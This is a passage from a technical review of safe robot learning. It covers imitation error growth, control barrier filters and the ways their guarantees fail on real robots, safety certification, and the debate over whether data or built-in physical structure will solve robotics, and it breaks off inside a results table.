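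As Li points out, passing the network's acceleration through RMP2-CLF would enforce the energy condition, but the reinforcement learning experiments did not do so.

### Learning where to step

Humanoid robots benefit even more from a hand-designed starting point, because a random policy falls over before it can learn much. Ahn, Lee and Sentis (2020), in *Data-Efficient and Safe Learning for Humanoid Locomotion*, built a walking policy around a very simple model, in which the robot is a single mass on a weightless leg:

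$$
\ddot x = \frac{g}{h}\,(x - p).
$$

Here $x$ is the horizontal position of the body, $h$ its height, $p$ the position of the foot and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A body that is ahead of its foot accelerates forwards, so the robot has to place the next foot in time. A planner calculates the foothold that would bring the body's velocity to zero a fixed time after the step.

The simple model ignores the mass of the legs and the rotation of the body, so its footholds are somewhat wrong. A network learns to correct them, and a safety filter moves each corrected foothold to one from which the robot can still avoid a fall, according to the simple model. A conventional controller then computes the joint torques. The network therefore chooses only the two coordinates of each foothold, instead of a torque for every joint at every control step.

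Ahn and colleagues trained two simulated humanoids, DRACO with 10 joints and ATLAS with 23, and repeated each experiment five times. A network that computed torques directly from the joint positions and velocities needed substantially more data and walked unnaturally. When it received only the quantities in the simple model, it never learned to walk. DeepLoco, which learns both the footholds and the torques, learned faster than the direct network on DRACO but did not work well on ATLAS in their implementation.

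They also tested their policy with parts removed. Without the planner, the network hardly improved, even though the safety filter was still active. Its random footholds were so poor that the filter moved many of them to nearly the same place, a problem Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. The planner avoids this by placing the first attempts among the safe footholds, where the filter lets them vary.

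Replacing the filter with a simple 10-centimetre limit on the correction still gave fairly good results. Much of the saving in data therefore seems to come from the planner and the conventional torque controller, and less from the filter.

A stricter filter sped up learning at first but produced a worse final policy. It required the robot to be able to recover from a fall in one step, while the looser filter allowed two. With the strict filter, the robot took shorter strides and walked more slowly. This is another example of bias, because the best footholds lay outside the set the strict filter allowed.

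### How quickly errors grow

Covariate shift makes imitation errors compound, and longer tasks make this worse. Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of making a serious mistake at each step and never recovers from one. On average, it spends about 5 steps in failure in a 100-step task and about 19, nearly four times as many, in a 200-step task. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the total error of behaviour cloning can grow in this way, with the square of the task's length. If the policy could recover immediately, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

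Stability determines how well a robot recovers from smaller errors. Let $e_t$ be its distance from the demonstrated path after $t$ steps. Suppose that each step adds a new error of up to $\eta$, and that the robot and its policy together multiply the existing distance by a factor $a$. Then

$$
e_{t+1} \le a\,e_t + \eta, \qquad e_T \le \eta\left(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}\right).
$$

The next table shows what this means for a task of 100 steps.

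| Factor $a$ | Largest distance from the path if $\eta$ is 1 mm | Largest $\eta$ that keeps the distance within 10 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 mm | 1 mm |
| 1 | 100 mm | 0.1 mm |
| 1.1 | about 138 m | 0.00007 mm |

In the sampling formula at the start, making the margin ten times smaller takes 100 times as much data. If the error $\eta$ shrinks with data at the same rate, a robot with $a = 1$ needs 100 times as much data as one with $a = 0.9$. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the data needed if $a = 1$ but hardly changes it if $a = 0.9$. No realistic amount of data is enough for $a = 1.1$. Reducing $a$ from 1 to 0.9 therefore saves far more data than discarding almost all the candidate policies, which saves 41%.

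Tu, Robey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* that, for some stable systems, the number of demonstrations needed grows more slowly than the length of the task.

A learned policy can destabilise a robot that is stable on its own. Suppose the robot's own dynamics multiply any deviation from the path by 0.9 at each step, and the expert never has to correct it. If every demonstration follows exactly the same path, the data contain no examples of how to react beside it. A policy that matches the expert perfectly on the path might react to a deviation by adding 0.2 times its size. The deviation would then grow by a factor of 1.1 at each step, and the training error would not reveal this because it is measured only on the path.

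Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot's dynamics are stable and the expert is smooth. More varied demonstrations can prevent this. A policy class in which every policy brings the robot back towards the path would also exclude such imitators, but this helps only if the class still contains a good imitation of the expert.

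The classes that guarantee arrival at a goal do not quite meet this requirement, since a robot can reach its goal by a very different route. Euclideanizing flows come close because the robot always moves straight to the goal in their hidden coordinates, so a sideways deviation shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. For example, a deviation of 0.4 at a distance of 4 becomes 0.2 at a distance of 2. In real coordinates, however, the learned map may stretch the deviation along the way. Contraction methods such as CDSP address such deviations directly.

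### Gradients from a rough model

The same factor $a$ affects how well reinforcement learning can use a simplified model of the robot. Suppose a policy parameter $\theta$ adds a small amount to the state at each step, so that $x_{t+1} = a x_t + \theta$. The effect of $\theta$ on the state after $T$ steps is

$$
\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial \theta} = 1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}.
$$

An algorithm could calculate this derivative from a model instead of estimating it from many random trials. But if the true factor is 1.1 and the model uses 1.15, the calculated effect after 50 steps is about 7,200 instead of 1,160, more than six times the true value. If a feedback controller lowers both factors by 0.3, to 0.8 and 0.85, the model's factor is still off by 0.05, but the error no longer builds up. The calculated effect is then about 6.7 instead of 5, which is only a third too large.

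Westenbroek, Levy and Fridovich-Keil (2023) use this idea in *Enabling Efficient, Reliable Real-World Reinforcement Learning with Approximate Physics-Based Models*. Their policy class contains a feedback controller that follows a planned path, and the simplified model supplies the derivatives for learning. The states come from the real robot, so an error in the model can distort the direction of an update but not the recorded states. With this method, a small car and a four-legged robot learned precise motions from only minutes of real-world data.

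## When the assumptions behind a guarantee fail

An inaccurate model can slow a robot's learning, and it can also make the robot crash even when its safety proof is correct. A typical proof assumes that the model and sensors are accurate, the controller reacts continuously, the motors deliver what the policy commands, collision checks cover the whole body, and the written constraints include every harm that matters. On a real robot, each of these assumptions is at least slightly false, and sometimes very false.

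### Brakes that are weaker than the model

Take the braking robot at the edge of its safe set, 0.25 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 1 metre per second. The model puts the braking strength at $b = 2$ metres per second squared, so $h = 0.25 - 1/4 = 0$, and full braking should stop the robot exactly at the wall. If the floor is dusty and the true deceleration is only 1.5, the speed at the wall follows from

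$$
v_{\text{wall}}^2 = v^2 - 2\,b_{\text{true}}\,d = 1 - 2 \times 1.5 \times 0.25 = 0.25 ,
$$

and the robot hits the wall at 0.5 metres per second. It needed 0.33 metres to stop.

A stricter filter could not have helped at that point. With the true brakes, even full braking changes $h$ at the rate $-v + (1.5/2)\,v = -0.25\,v$, so $h$ becomes negative whatever the robot does. The safe set itself contains states from which this robot cannot stop. The repair is to define the set with the weakest braking that the engineer considers possible:

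$$
h_{\text{robust}} = d - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 1.5} .
$$

Under full braking, this function never decreases as long as the real brakes deliver at least 1.5. But the robot must then keep a third more stopping distance at any given speed, or drive about 13% slower at any given distance, even when the floor is clean.

Often an engineer cannot trace the model's errors to a single number. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses a general margin $c$ in a discrete-time barrier condition,

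$$
h\big(\hat f(x_t, u_t)\big) - c \ \ge\ (1-\gamma)\,h(x_t) ,
$$

where $\hat f$ is the model's prediction of the next state. If the model never overestimates the next value of $h$ by more than $c$, the real robot satisfies the ordinary condition without the margin. The paper certifies the size of $c$ from data. If the model happens to be exact, the margin is wasted space: a robot that starts far from a wall can never get closer than $c/\gamma$. With $c$ at 1 centimetre and $\gamma$ at 0.1 per step, that is 10 centimetres.

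Experiments suggest that barrier filters help when the model is wrong, though they don't restore the guarantee. In *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), a learned component assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0. On 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second, a planner without a filter was unsafe on 3 layouts when the true friction was 0.85 and on 7 when it was 0.70. With the filter, these numbers fell to 0 and 1, and the robot reached its goal more often. With only 16 layouts, even the larger difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.07$).

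*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a simulation in which a humanoid with an inaccurate model is commanded to take sideways steps that would make its feet collide. A robust barrier filter kept the feet apart, whereas without a filter they overlapped by more than 3 centimetres. Because the baseline had no filter, the comparison doesn't show how much the robust margin contributed.

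*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) tested a physical seven-joint arm carrying 6.8 kilograms, slightly different from the weight assumed in the model. The new method, which plans ahead under a safety constraint, was safe in 80% of runs, compared with 40% for a safety filter and 30% for ordinary planning with a model. The gain is large, but the method still failed in one run out of five, which is far short of a guarantee.

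An error margin can also become too large to be useful. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a filter based on a learned model on a simulated runner with a speed limit, where the model's error margin exceeded the typical values of the barrier function. The filter reduced the violation rate only from 97.9% to 82.8%, while the return fell by 70%. According to the paper, the filter was effectively inactive in most states because the runner was already so far outside the safe set that the condition no longer restricted its actions.

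### Measuring the error while the robot runs

Worst-case margins make a robot behave as if its brakes were always at their weakest. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) argues that data collected during operation can reduce this caution, because much of the uncertainty is about fixed quantities that the robot can learn. If a few test stops showed that the brakes slow the robot by between 1.9 and 2 metres per second squared, it would need to allow only 0.26 metres to stop from 1 metre per second, instead of 0.33. That estimate would be wrong on a wet patch further along the corridor, where the robot would brake less strongly.

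In *Robust Control Barrier Functions using Uncertainty Estimation with Application to Mobile Robots*, Das and Burdick (2024) continuously estimate changing disturbances and derive a bound on the estimation error, so the safety margin has to cover only that error. They tested the method on a real tracked robot on slopes that pushed it off course. *Dynamic Constraint Reconstruction Based Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2026) similarly recalculates the margin at every step. A simulated arm stayed within its joint limits under all three disturbance patterns, but that check used the true disturbances, which would not be known on a real robot.

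People's movements are harder to model than slopes. In the thesis that also proposed averaging with a control prior, Cheng used Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate the uncertainty of their predictions, to learn how other agents' movements deviate from a simple model. A robust barrier condition then accounts for every deviation within the learned bounds. In 1,000 simulated trials with 3 to 12 other agents, about half of which did not try to avoid others, the robot collided in 1.5% of trials, compared with 15% for an ordinary barrier function. Its average clearance in the other trials hardly changed, so the bounds did not make it much more conservative.

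Cheng is nevertheless sceptical about how much safety such bounds can provide. They hold with probability $1-\delta$, and in the published work Cheng reviewed, $\delta$ was almost never below 0.001. For a car that replans every two seconds, that allows a violation about every 33 minutes. Cheng estimates that human drivers achieve a $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$ or better, which at the same replanning rate is one violation in more than six years of driving.

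Cheng tested learned models on recorded traffic from German highways to find out whether they could reach that level. The test favored the models, which knew which lane each car was heading for and faced only situations that also occurred in the training data. Gaussian models were reasonably accurate down to a $\delta$ of about 0.01 and highly inaccurate below it. Mixtures of up to four Gaussians did no better. Real drivers swerve only occasionally, but more often than the thin tails of a Gaussian allow.

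Methods that assume no particular distribution avoid this error but need far more data, since measuring the frequency of a one-in-a-million event requires several million trajectories. In Cheng's tests, the smallest $\delta$ that a model could predict accurately was inversely proportional to the amount of data. By extrapolation, a $\delta$ of $10^{-8}$ would require trillions of kilometres of driving data, about the distance that all the cars and trucks in the United States cover in a year. Cheng's alternative is a kind of contract that gives every agent some loose responsibilities towards the others. This replaces a statistical assumption about drivers with the assumption that they will meet these responsibilities, which can also fail.

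### Between two updates

The barrier proof requires the condition to hold at every instant, but a digital controller computes an action and holds it until the next update. Suppose the braking robot is 0.3 metres from the wall and moving at 1 metre per second, so that $h = 0.05$. With $\gamma = 10$, the condition permits an acceleration of $-1$ metre per second squared, which is half the available braking. A controller that updates five times a second holds this action for 0.2 seconds. In that time the robot covers 0.18 metres and slows to 0.8 metres per second. It then needs 0.16 metres to stop but has only 0.12, so it hits the wall at 0.4 metres per second even under full braking, although the model was perfect and the held action satisfied the condition when it was computed.

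At 50 updates a second, $h$ is still 0.04 at the next update, and the robot can brake harder in time. Lowering $\gamma$ to 2 also works, even with the slow controller, but the robot then brakes earlier.

Most engineers rely on fast updates. Bahati, Ong and Ames (2023), in *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, prove when this is justified: for any small enlargement of the safe set, some update interval is short enough to keep the robot inside the enlarged set. The robot may still leave the original set slightly. To prevent that, they add a push away from the boundary,

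$$
u = u_{\text{safe}} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,A^\top ,
$$

where $A$ again describes how the action affects $\dot h$. The original set is then forward invariant if the update interval satisfies

$$
T < \frac{\mu}{B\,(\varepsilon L + M)} .
$$

Here $\mu$ is the least influence the action has on $h$ near the boundary, $B$ is the fastest the state can change, and $L$ and $M$ limit how quickly the original controller's output and $A$, respectively, vary with the state.

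In a simulation of one car following another, the adjusted controller stayed safe when it updated often enough. Bahati and colleagues concede that the constants are hard to find and the bound is overly cautious, because it assumes the state always drifts as fast as possible. They therefore also propose updating the action whenever the condition is about to fail, instead of at fixed intervals. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the action. At the edge of its safe set, the braking robot is already braking as hard as it can, so the extra push has no effect and the engineer still needs a margin. *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control* (2025) builds the effect of held actions into the barrier condition, including for distance limits on robots that control their acceleration.

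The guarantee also assumes an update rate. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, ran a barrier filter on a Unitree G1 at a nominal 50 updates per second. The control loop exceeded its 20-millisecond limit 461 times, and the longest cycle took 36.8 milliseconds.

### Commands and the arm that follows them

The same experiment measured how closely a real arm follows its commands. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset steered the G1 to operate one of two wall switches with a rigid tool on its wrist. The operator then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other switch, and the filter had to keep the tool at least 50 millimetres away.

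The commanded position never came closer than 50.00 millimetres. The measured position reached 49.04 millimetres, because the arm lagged behind its command and kept moving briefly after the command stopped. The arm therefore satisfied the constraint only approximately, although the command satisfied it exactly. An error of one millimetre hardly matters with a 50-millimetre margin, but an arm that moved at 1 metre per second and lagged by 50 milliseconds would use up the whole margin.

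The tool never touched the wrong switch in 12 rounds. If the rounds were independent, the true rate of touching the wrong switch could still be as high as 22% per round, at 95% confidence. In one round, the tool moved past the edge of the modelled obstacle and the software could no longer construct its constraints, so the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator intervened. The freeze was harmless because the robot was standing still.

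RMP2 and most of the learned motion policies depend on accurate tracking too. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) states that its guarantee for joint velocities extends to the real arm only if a low-level controller follows those velocities accurately.

### Gaps between the checked points

Wilkinson and colleagues mainly address a different gap. A filter can check only a finite number of points on the robot, like the nine control points on Li's three-link arm, and a thin obstacle might touch the surface between two of them. Their solution is to enlarge every obstacle by the spacing of the points. Suppose every surface point $p$ lies less than $\varepsilon$ from some checked point $y$, and the filter keeps every checked point at least $\varepsilon$ from the obstacle $O$. Then

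$$
\operatorname{dist}(p, O) \ \ge\ \operatorname{dist}(y, O) - \lVert p - y\rVert \ >\ \varepsilon - \varepsilon = 0 ,
$$

and no part of the surface can touch the obstacle.

A seven-joint Franka arm needed 30 points for $\varepsilon = 10$ centimetres and 121 for $\varepsilon = 5$ centimetres. Using fewer points makes the calculation faster but keeps the arm out of narrow spaces. A link 10 centimetres thick needs a gap of roughly 30 centimetres when $\varepsilon$ is 10 centimetres and roughly 20 when it is 5. When $\varepsilon$ was 20 centimetres or more, the enlarged obstacles filled so much of the workspace that the filter sometimes found no permitted action.

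In one test, a person tried to steer the real arm into fixed obstacles. In a later test, a second arm carrying a ball moved into the workspace. The barrier function stayed positive at every checked point in the runs that Wilkinson and colleagues plot. The software calculated the second arm's position from that arm's own joint sensors, so these tests did not involve cameras. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the first few links have too few joints behind them to avoid every obstacle, and that no action can protect the base because it is bolted down.

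The robot's shape also changes when it picks something up. *WBAG* (2026), a safety filter for policies that turn camera images and written instructions into actions, covers the whole arm and the object in its gripper. A comparison method guarded only a simplified shape around the gripper, and its constraint remained satisfied even when an upper link or the held object hit an obstacle. Searching the fuller geometry for possible contacts took about 20 milliseconds, three quarters of the filter's running time, and a slower filter updates less often.

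### Errors in perception

A barrier function uses the robot's estimate of its position, which can be inside the safe region when the robot is actually outside it. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, demonstrated this with a modified Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. It drove forward at 1 metre per second, estimated its position with a camera, and had to stay within 2 metres of its starting point. With an ordinary barrier filter, the estimated position stayed within the limit, but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds.

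Their repair makes the barrier condition hold for every state the robot might really be in. If the estimate $\hat x$ is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the linear condition $Au \ge c$ becomes

$$
A(\hat x)\,u \ \ge\ c(\hat x) + \epsilon\,\big(\ell_c + \ell_A \lVert u\rVert\big) ,
$$

where $\ell_c$ and $\ell_A$ limit how quickly $c$ and $A$ change with the state. For a robot that sets its own velocity, this simply means stopping $\epsilon$ early. Cosner and colleagues compared the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system and chose $\epsilon = 0.4$ metres, a fifth of the permitted distance. With this margin, the true position stayed within the limit as well.

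A measured error bound may not hold outside the conditions in which it was measured. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) relates the worst-case perception error to the density of the training data, so the bound is weaker where examples are sparse. In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) construct robust controllers without knowing the size of the error in advance and test them in simulation.

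If a camera misses a pillar, the pillar doesn't appear in $h$, and larger margins around the detected obstacles don't help. An engineer can treat all space as occupied until the sensors have confirmed that it is free. The robot must then be able to stop within the confirmed free space. With 1 metre of it ahead, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² may travel at no more than $\sqrt{2 \times 2 \times 1} = 2$ metres per second. This rule works for blind corners, but it fails for a glass door that the camera registers as empty space.

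An extra margin of distance can keep some of the remaining errors from causing a collision. In hardware tests for *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the value of a learned barrier function briefly fell below zero, which meant the robot had formally left its safe set. The margin prevented a collision while the filter brought the value back above zero.

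### Harms that nobody wrote down

If a robot's only constraint is to keep a minimum distance from people, it can still tip a cup of hot coffee over someone's lap from a permitted distance. In a more realistic case from *WBAG*, a comparison method's constraints covered only a list of obstacles, and the robot picked up an object that was neither on the list nor part of its task.

A safety filter can fail because it permits too much, as well as because its prohibitions are incomplete. A robot that operates a switch has to touch it, so its filter must allow some contact. Liu and colleagues tested two versions of this permission in simulations of a G1 pressing a button with its index finger. The first let any part of the robot touch the button and its guard. When the commanded motion pivoted the finger, the middle finger pressed on the guard with a force of 8 newtons or more in all three test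 layouts. The second let only the tip of the index finger touch the button, and the robot pressed it every time without any other contact. The filter on the physical robot still used the broader permission, and its constraints covered the tool but not the rest of the arm.

A proof takes its constraints as given, so it cannot reveal a missing one. Engineers have to look for omissions in other ways, such as listing how the robot could hurt someone and studying near misses.

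### What certification demands

That search for hazards is also the first step in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with systems whose failure could injure people. Its general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. At Safety Integrity Level 3 (SIL 3), the second highest of four levels, a function in continuous use must average fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours. By the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure. Certification therefore also relies on analysis of the design, redundant hardware and a documented development process. A mathematical proof can support certification, but an assessor will also want evidence for its assumptions, such as brake tests and a timer that detects late control cycles.

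Learned policies are hard to fit into this system. According to a report in Mint, traditional industrial robots follow fixed rules and are "deterministic", while humanoids are "probabilistic" because of their AI. Companies respond by separating the safety system from the AI that performs the task. For example, NVIDIA says the main chip in its Halos for Robotics platform contains a "safety island" that has its own power, clocks and connections, is physically isolated from the processors that run the AI, and can meet SIL 3. The software can also keep AI applications and safety-critical functions in separate virtual machines. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is building Halos into its system for detecting people.

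Isolation can keep a crash in the AI software from disabling the safety system, but it doesn't make the detection of people more accurate. A SIL 3 rating for the hardware doesn't measure how often the system misses people. NVIDIA also lists ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, as an emerging standard.

An emergency stop that cuts the power usually leaves a wheeled robot or an arm with brakes standing where it is, but it makes a humanoid fall over, and some humanoids weigh nearly 90 kilograms. In barrier-function terms, a humanoid may have no simple backup manoeuvre that is safe from every state. Mint reports that Neura Robotics designed its humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself, while Dexmate avoids the problem by putting its robots on heavy wheeled bases. Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.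 An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying what happens when a humanoid loses its stability, and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

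## How much to build in and how much to learn

Every piece of built-in structure is an assumption that can fail, which is a reason to build in as little as possible. But Li points out that although RMP2 can represent any policy that an ordinary neural network can, its benefits disappear if the robot learns every task map and every subtask.

A policy class that contains every policy includes some that drive the gripper into the table, so no proof can show that all its members are safe. A safety guarantee therefore requires excluding some policies, and the restriction should be judged by how many good policies it excludes along with the bad ones.

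### What a guarantee rules out

The $\tanh$ limit on a joint angle rules out only commands at or beyond the limit, which are unwanted. SEDS rules out far more, including the detour around a cabinet door. Euclideanizing flows allow such detours and still guarantee that the robot reaches its goal, so a better construction can sometimes recover good policies without giving up the guarantee.

A barrier layer falls in between. It never changes an action that already meets the barrier condition, so it can represent every policy that always meets that condition. Some safe policies violate the condition because they brake later than it allows. A larger $\gamma$ admits more of them, but the robot then depends more on fast updates and an accurate model.

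Two policy classes can also contain the same good policy but differ in how easily an algorithm finds it. In the RMP2 experiments, for example, a hand-designed starting point raised the reward only on the hardest tasks.

### The case for learning almost everything

The best-known argument against built-in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson*, in which the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton (2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system if computing power were fixed, but far more computing power becomes available over slightly longer than a typical research project.

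For robots, this argument works only if computing power can replace practice, because cheaper processors don't make an hour on a real arm cheaper. Simulation is the obvious way to replace it. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an editorial defending traditional engineering, Goldberg (2025) accepts that simulated data works well for robots that walk or fly.

Infobae describes BeyondMimic, a system from the University of California, Berkeley and Stanford that trains a humanoid robot using about 2.5 hours of recorded human movement. The researchers adapted each motion to the weight, joints and motors of a Unitree G1. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot for matching the motion and penalising jerky movements, risky joint angles and unwanted contact between parts of its body. A generative model learned to combine the resulting movements, so the robot could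 follow joystick commands or avoid obstacles without retraining for each task.

After tests in simulation, the researchers tried 30 motion sequences on a real G1, which ran, did spinning kicks and turned aerial cartwheels. In 70.8% of comparisons, volunteers found its walking and running more natural than the standard controller's. The system still uses knowledge of the robot, but puts it in the training data and the reward instead of the policy class. The reward penalizes unsafe joint angles, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot avoids them.

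Goldberg considers simulation much less reliable for manipulation. A difference of less than a millimetre can determine whether a gripper holds a glass or drops it, and so can friction and small deformations that are hard to measure. PyRUA-DataFarm's synthetic data has since worked on real robots, which weakens this objection, though only for five tasks.

In a passage of his essay that *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces, Sutton also advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects or symmetries, because the complexity of the world is endless. He argues that researchers should build in only methods that can discover this complexity. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in 2019 that people had designed much of what made learning succeed. Convolutional networks, for example, apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in an image, so they don't have to relearn what a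 cup looks like in each position.

The claim about endless complexity describes crumpled laundry well, but it fits some other parts of robotics less well. Apart from small effects such as bending, the tip position of the three-link arm depends only on three lengths and three angles, and a short formula computes it from them.

The last step in the argument is that robots will improve with data as language models did. Six roboticists debated this at a major robotics conference in Atlanta in May 2025. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents their debate on the long-term influence of methods that train generative models on large sets of demonstrations instead of using explicit physical models.

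In the debate covered by MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, two of the speakers, Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake, argued for learning from data. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the set of demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from mistakes in ways that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Rus's group uses sensors to record volunteers' muscle movement, gaze and fingertip pressure as they chop and pour, partly to capture rare events that a hand-written model would miss.

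Learning from data is also least efficient for rare events. If a jug slips once in 10,000 pours, it takes about 30,000 recorded pours to have a 95% chance of seeing a slip. Leslie Kaelbling, who argued for models, warned in the same debate of systems that work until they suddenly fail. Tedrake's example shows that recovery can emerge from data, but it doesn't show how often that recovery fails.

### Checking the 100,000-year data gap

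Goldberg's number is the best known on the other side of the dispute. The Robot Report contrasts it with the belief of technology leaders such as Elon Musk and Jensen Huang that humanoids will perform surgery or replace factory workers within a few years.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train current vision-language models. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many robots and operators had collected in less than a year. At that rate, collecting as much robot data would take about 100,000 years.

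Goldberg bases the conversion into years on a social media post by Kevin Black of the robotics company Physical Intelligence. For text, it's easy to check. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute without ever stopping. The reading time is

$$
\frac{15\times 10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 525{,}600}\ \approx\ 86{,}000\ \text{years},
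$$

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. So the figure has the right order of magnitude.

The comparison with robots is much less reliable. An hour of reading covers about 20,000 tokens. An hour of motion by a seven-joint arm, recorded 50 times a second, contains 1.26 million joint positions, plus video. Most of these measurements are almost identical to the ones before them, so there is no obvious way to convert hours of text into hours of motion.

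The rate of collection can also change quickly. Ambi Robotics, a company that Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of data in four years while its robots sorted over 100 million packages. At that rate of 5.5 years of data per year, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 18,000 years. If robots collected one year of data in the first year and doubled that amount every year after, the total would pass 100,000 years in the 17th year. A fleet of 10,000 robots working around the clock would need ten years.

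Closing the gap of 876 million hours would cost about $94 billion at PyRUA-DataFarm's average of $107 an hour, if the price stayed the same at that scale. Variety could be harder to buy, since a robot would learn little about laundry from handling a hundred million packages.

The target may be the weakest part of the calculation. It assumes that a robot needs as much data of its own as a vision-language model needs, but many robot policies start from such a model. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist's blog post about the debate, explains that these policies train on web images and text, recordings of people and AI-generated video as well as robot data. Building in known kinematics would reduce the target further. The 100,000-year figure therefore shows how little robot data existed in 2025, but is a poor forecast of when general-purpose robots will arrive.

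### The case for building structure in

Goldberg does not dispute Sutton's long-term trend and expects learned methods to produce general-purpose robots eventually, but he argues for structure until then. Engineers already have methods based on geometry and physics, such as motion planning and inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put a gripper in a given place. They can test each module separately and often guarantee that it works. Combining these methods with learning makes some robots reliable enough to sell. Those robots collect real data while they work, which improves them and helps them learn related skills.

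Goldberg's two examples are Ambi's sorting machines and Waymo's robot taxis. The evidence on Waymo is second-hand, and Goldberg has an interest in Ambi's success. Still, Ambi's figures give a sense of what such a combination can do. If the 22 years of data are operating time, each robot sorts around 520 packages an hour. Goldberg says the robots drop a package a few times an hour, and three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%. That rate is acceptable for parcels when a person is available to help, but not for a robot that lifts patients.

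In the Atlanta debate, Aude Billard argued that robot data is scarce, simulations are still limited and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling up data without structure risks producing brittle systems. Frank Park added that physics and biology offer principles of motion, force and compliance that data-driven methods cannot fully capture on their own.

Rus replied that physical models work in controlled settings but their assumptions fail outside them. This is true of friction, cloth and human behaviour, which also cause many failures of formal guarantees. But link lengths and joint limits are the same in a kitchen as in a laboratory. Much of the disagreement goes away if each side applies its argument only to the kinds of knowledge it fits.

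Animesh Garg took a middle position. He gave examples of collaborative manipulation in which robots trained only on raw data struggled with unusual cases that a physics-informed model could predict. Tedrake also thought robotics would probably need both data and models, and that it was unsettled which would play the larger role.

Cheaper hardware is shifting the balance towards data. According to the blog post, a complete Mobile ALOHA kit, with four arms for teleoperation, costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to. The blogger once favoured planning and hand-designed modules, but now expects data to solve robotics eventually. In this view, robots will still have modules, but engineers will train the modules from data and divide the work among them according to what data is available.

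The post also predicts that teleoperation will reach its limits and that robots will then improve through their own practice. Safety during training would matter more in that case, because the robots would try actions that no person had demonstrated.

### Can data alone make a robot safe?

With enough robots, testing could in principle show that a policy is safe. Demonstrating SIL 3 through testing alone takes about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 3,400 years for one robot. A fleet of 10,000 robots would accumulate those hours in about four months. But if the policy failed dangerously once every 10,000 hours, the same test would produce about 3,000 dangerous failures. Any change to the policy would also restart the count, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

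Training a policy only on safe motions does not guarantee that it will be safe, because a small error can take the robot into situations the data doesn't cover. However, the last part of Li's thesis contains evidence that the way people collect data can make a policy safer, even when the reward is completely wrong.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) studied algorithms that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions themselves. It replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by $-1$. Reinforcement learning is usually very sensitive to reward errors, so one would expect the resulting policies to be useless.

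The researchers trained around 16,000 policies with five algorithms. The main tests used 15 simulated locomotion datasets from the D4RL benchmark and 15 simulated manipulation tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. In these tests, they trained each combination of algorithm, dataset and reward with ten random seeds and ran every final policy for 50 episodes.

One of the locomotion tasks uses a hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. An episode ends when the hopper falls, or after 1,000 steps. The half-cheetah is a two-legged runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps. The next table shows results for ATAC, one of the algorithms. A score of 100 roughly matches an expert's performance. "Medium" data comes from one policy of middling quality, "medium-replay" data from many different policies, and "medium-expert" data from a middling policy and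 an expert.

| Dataset and measure | Behaviour cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium: score | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium: steps per episode | 541 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Hopper, medium-replay: score | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
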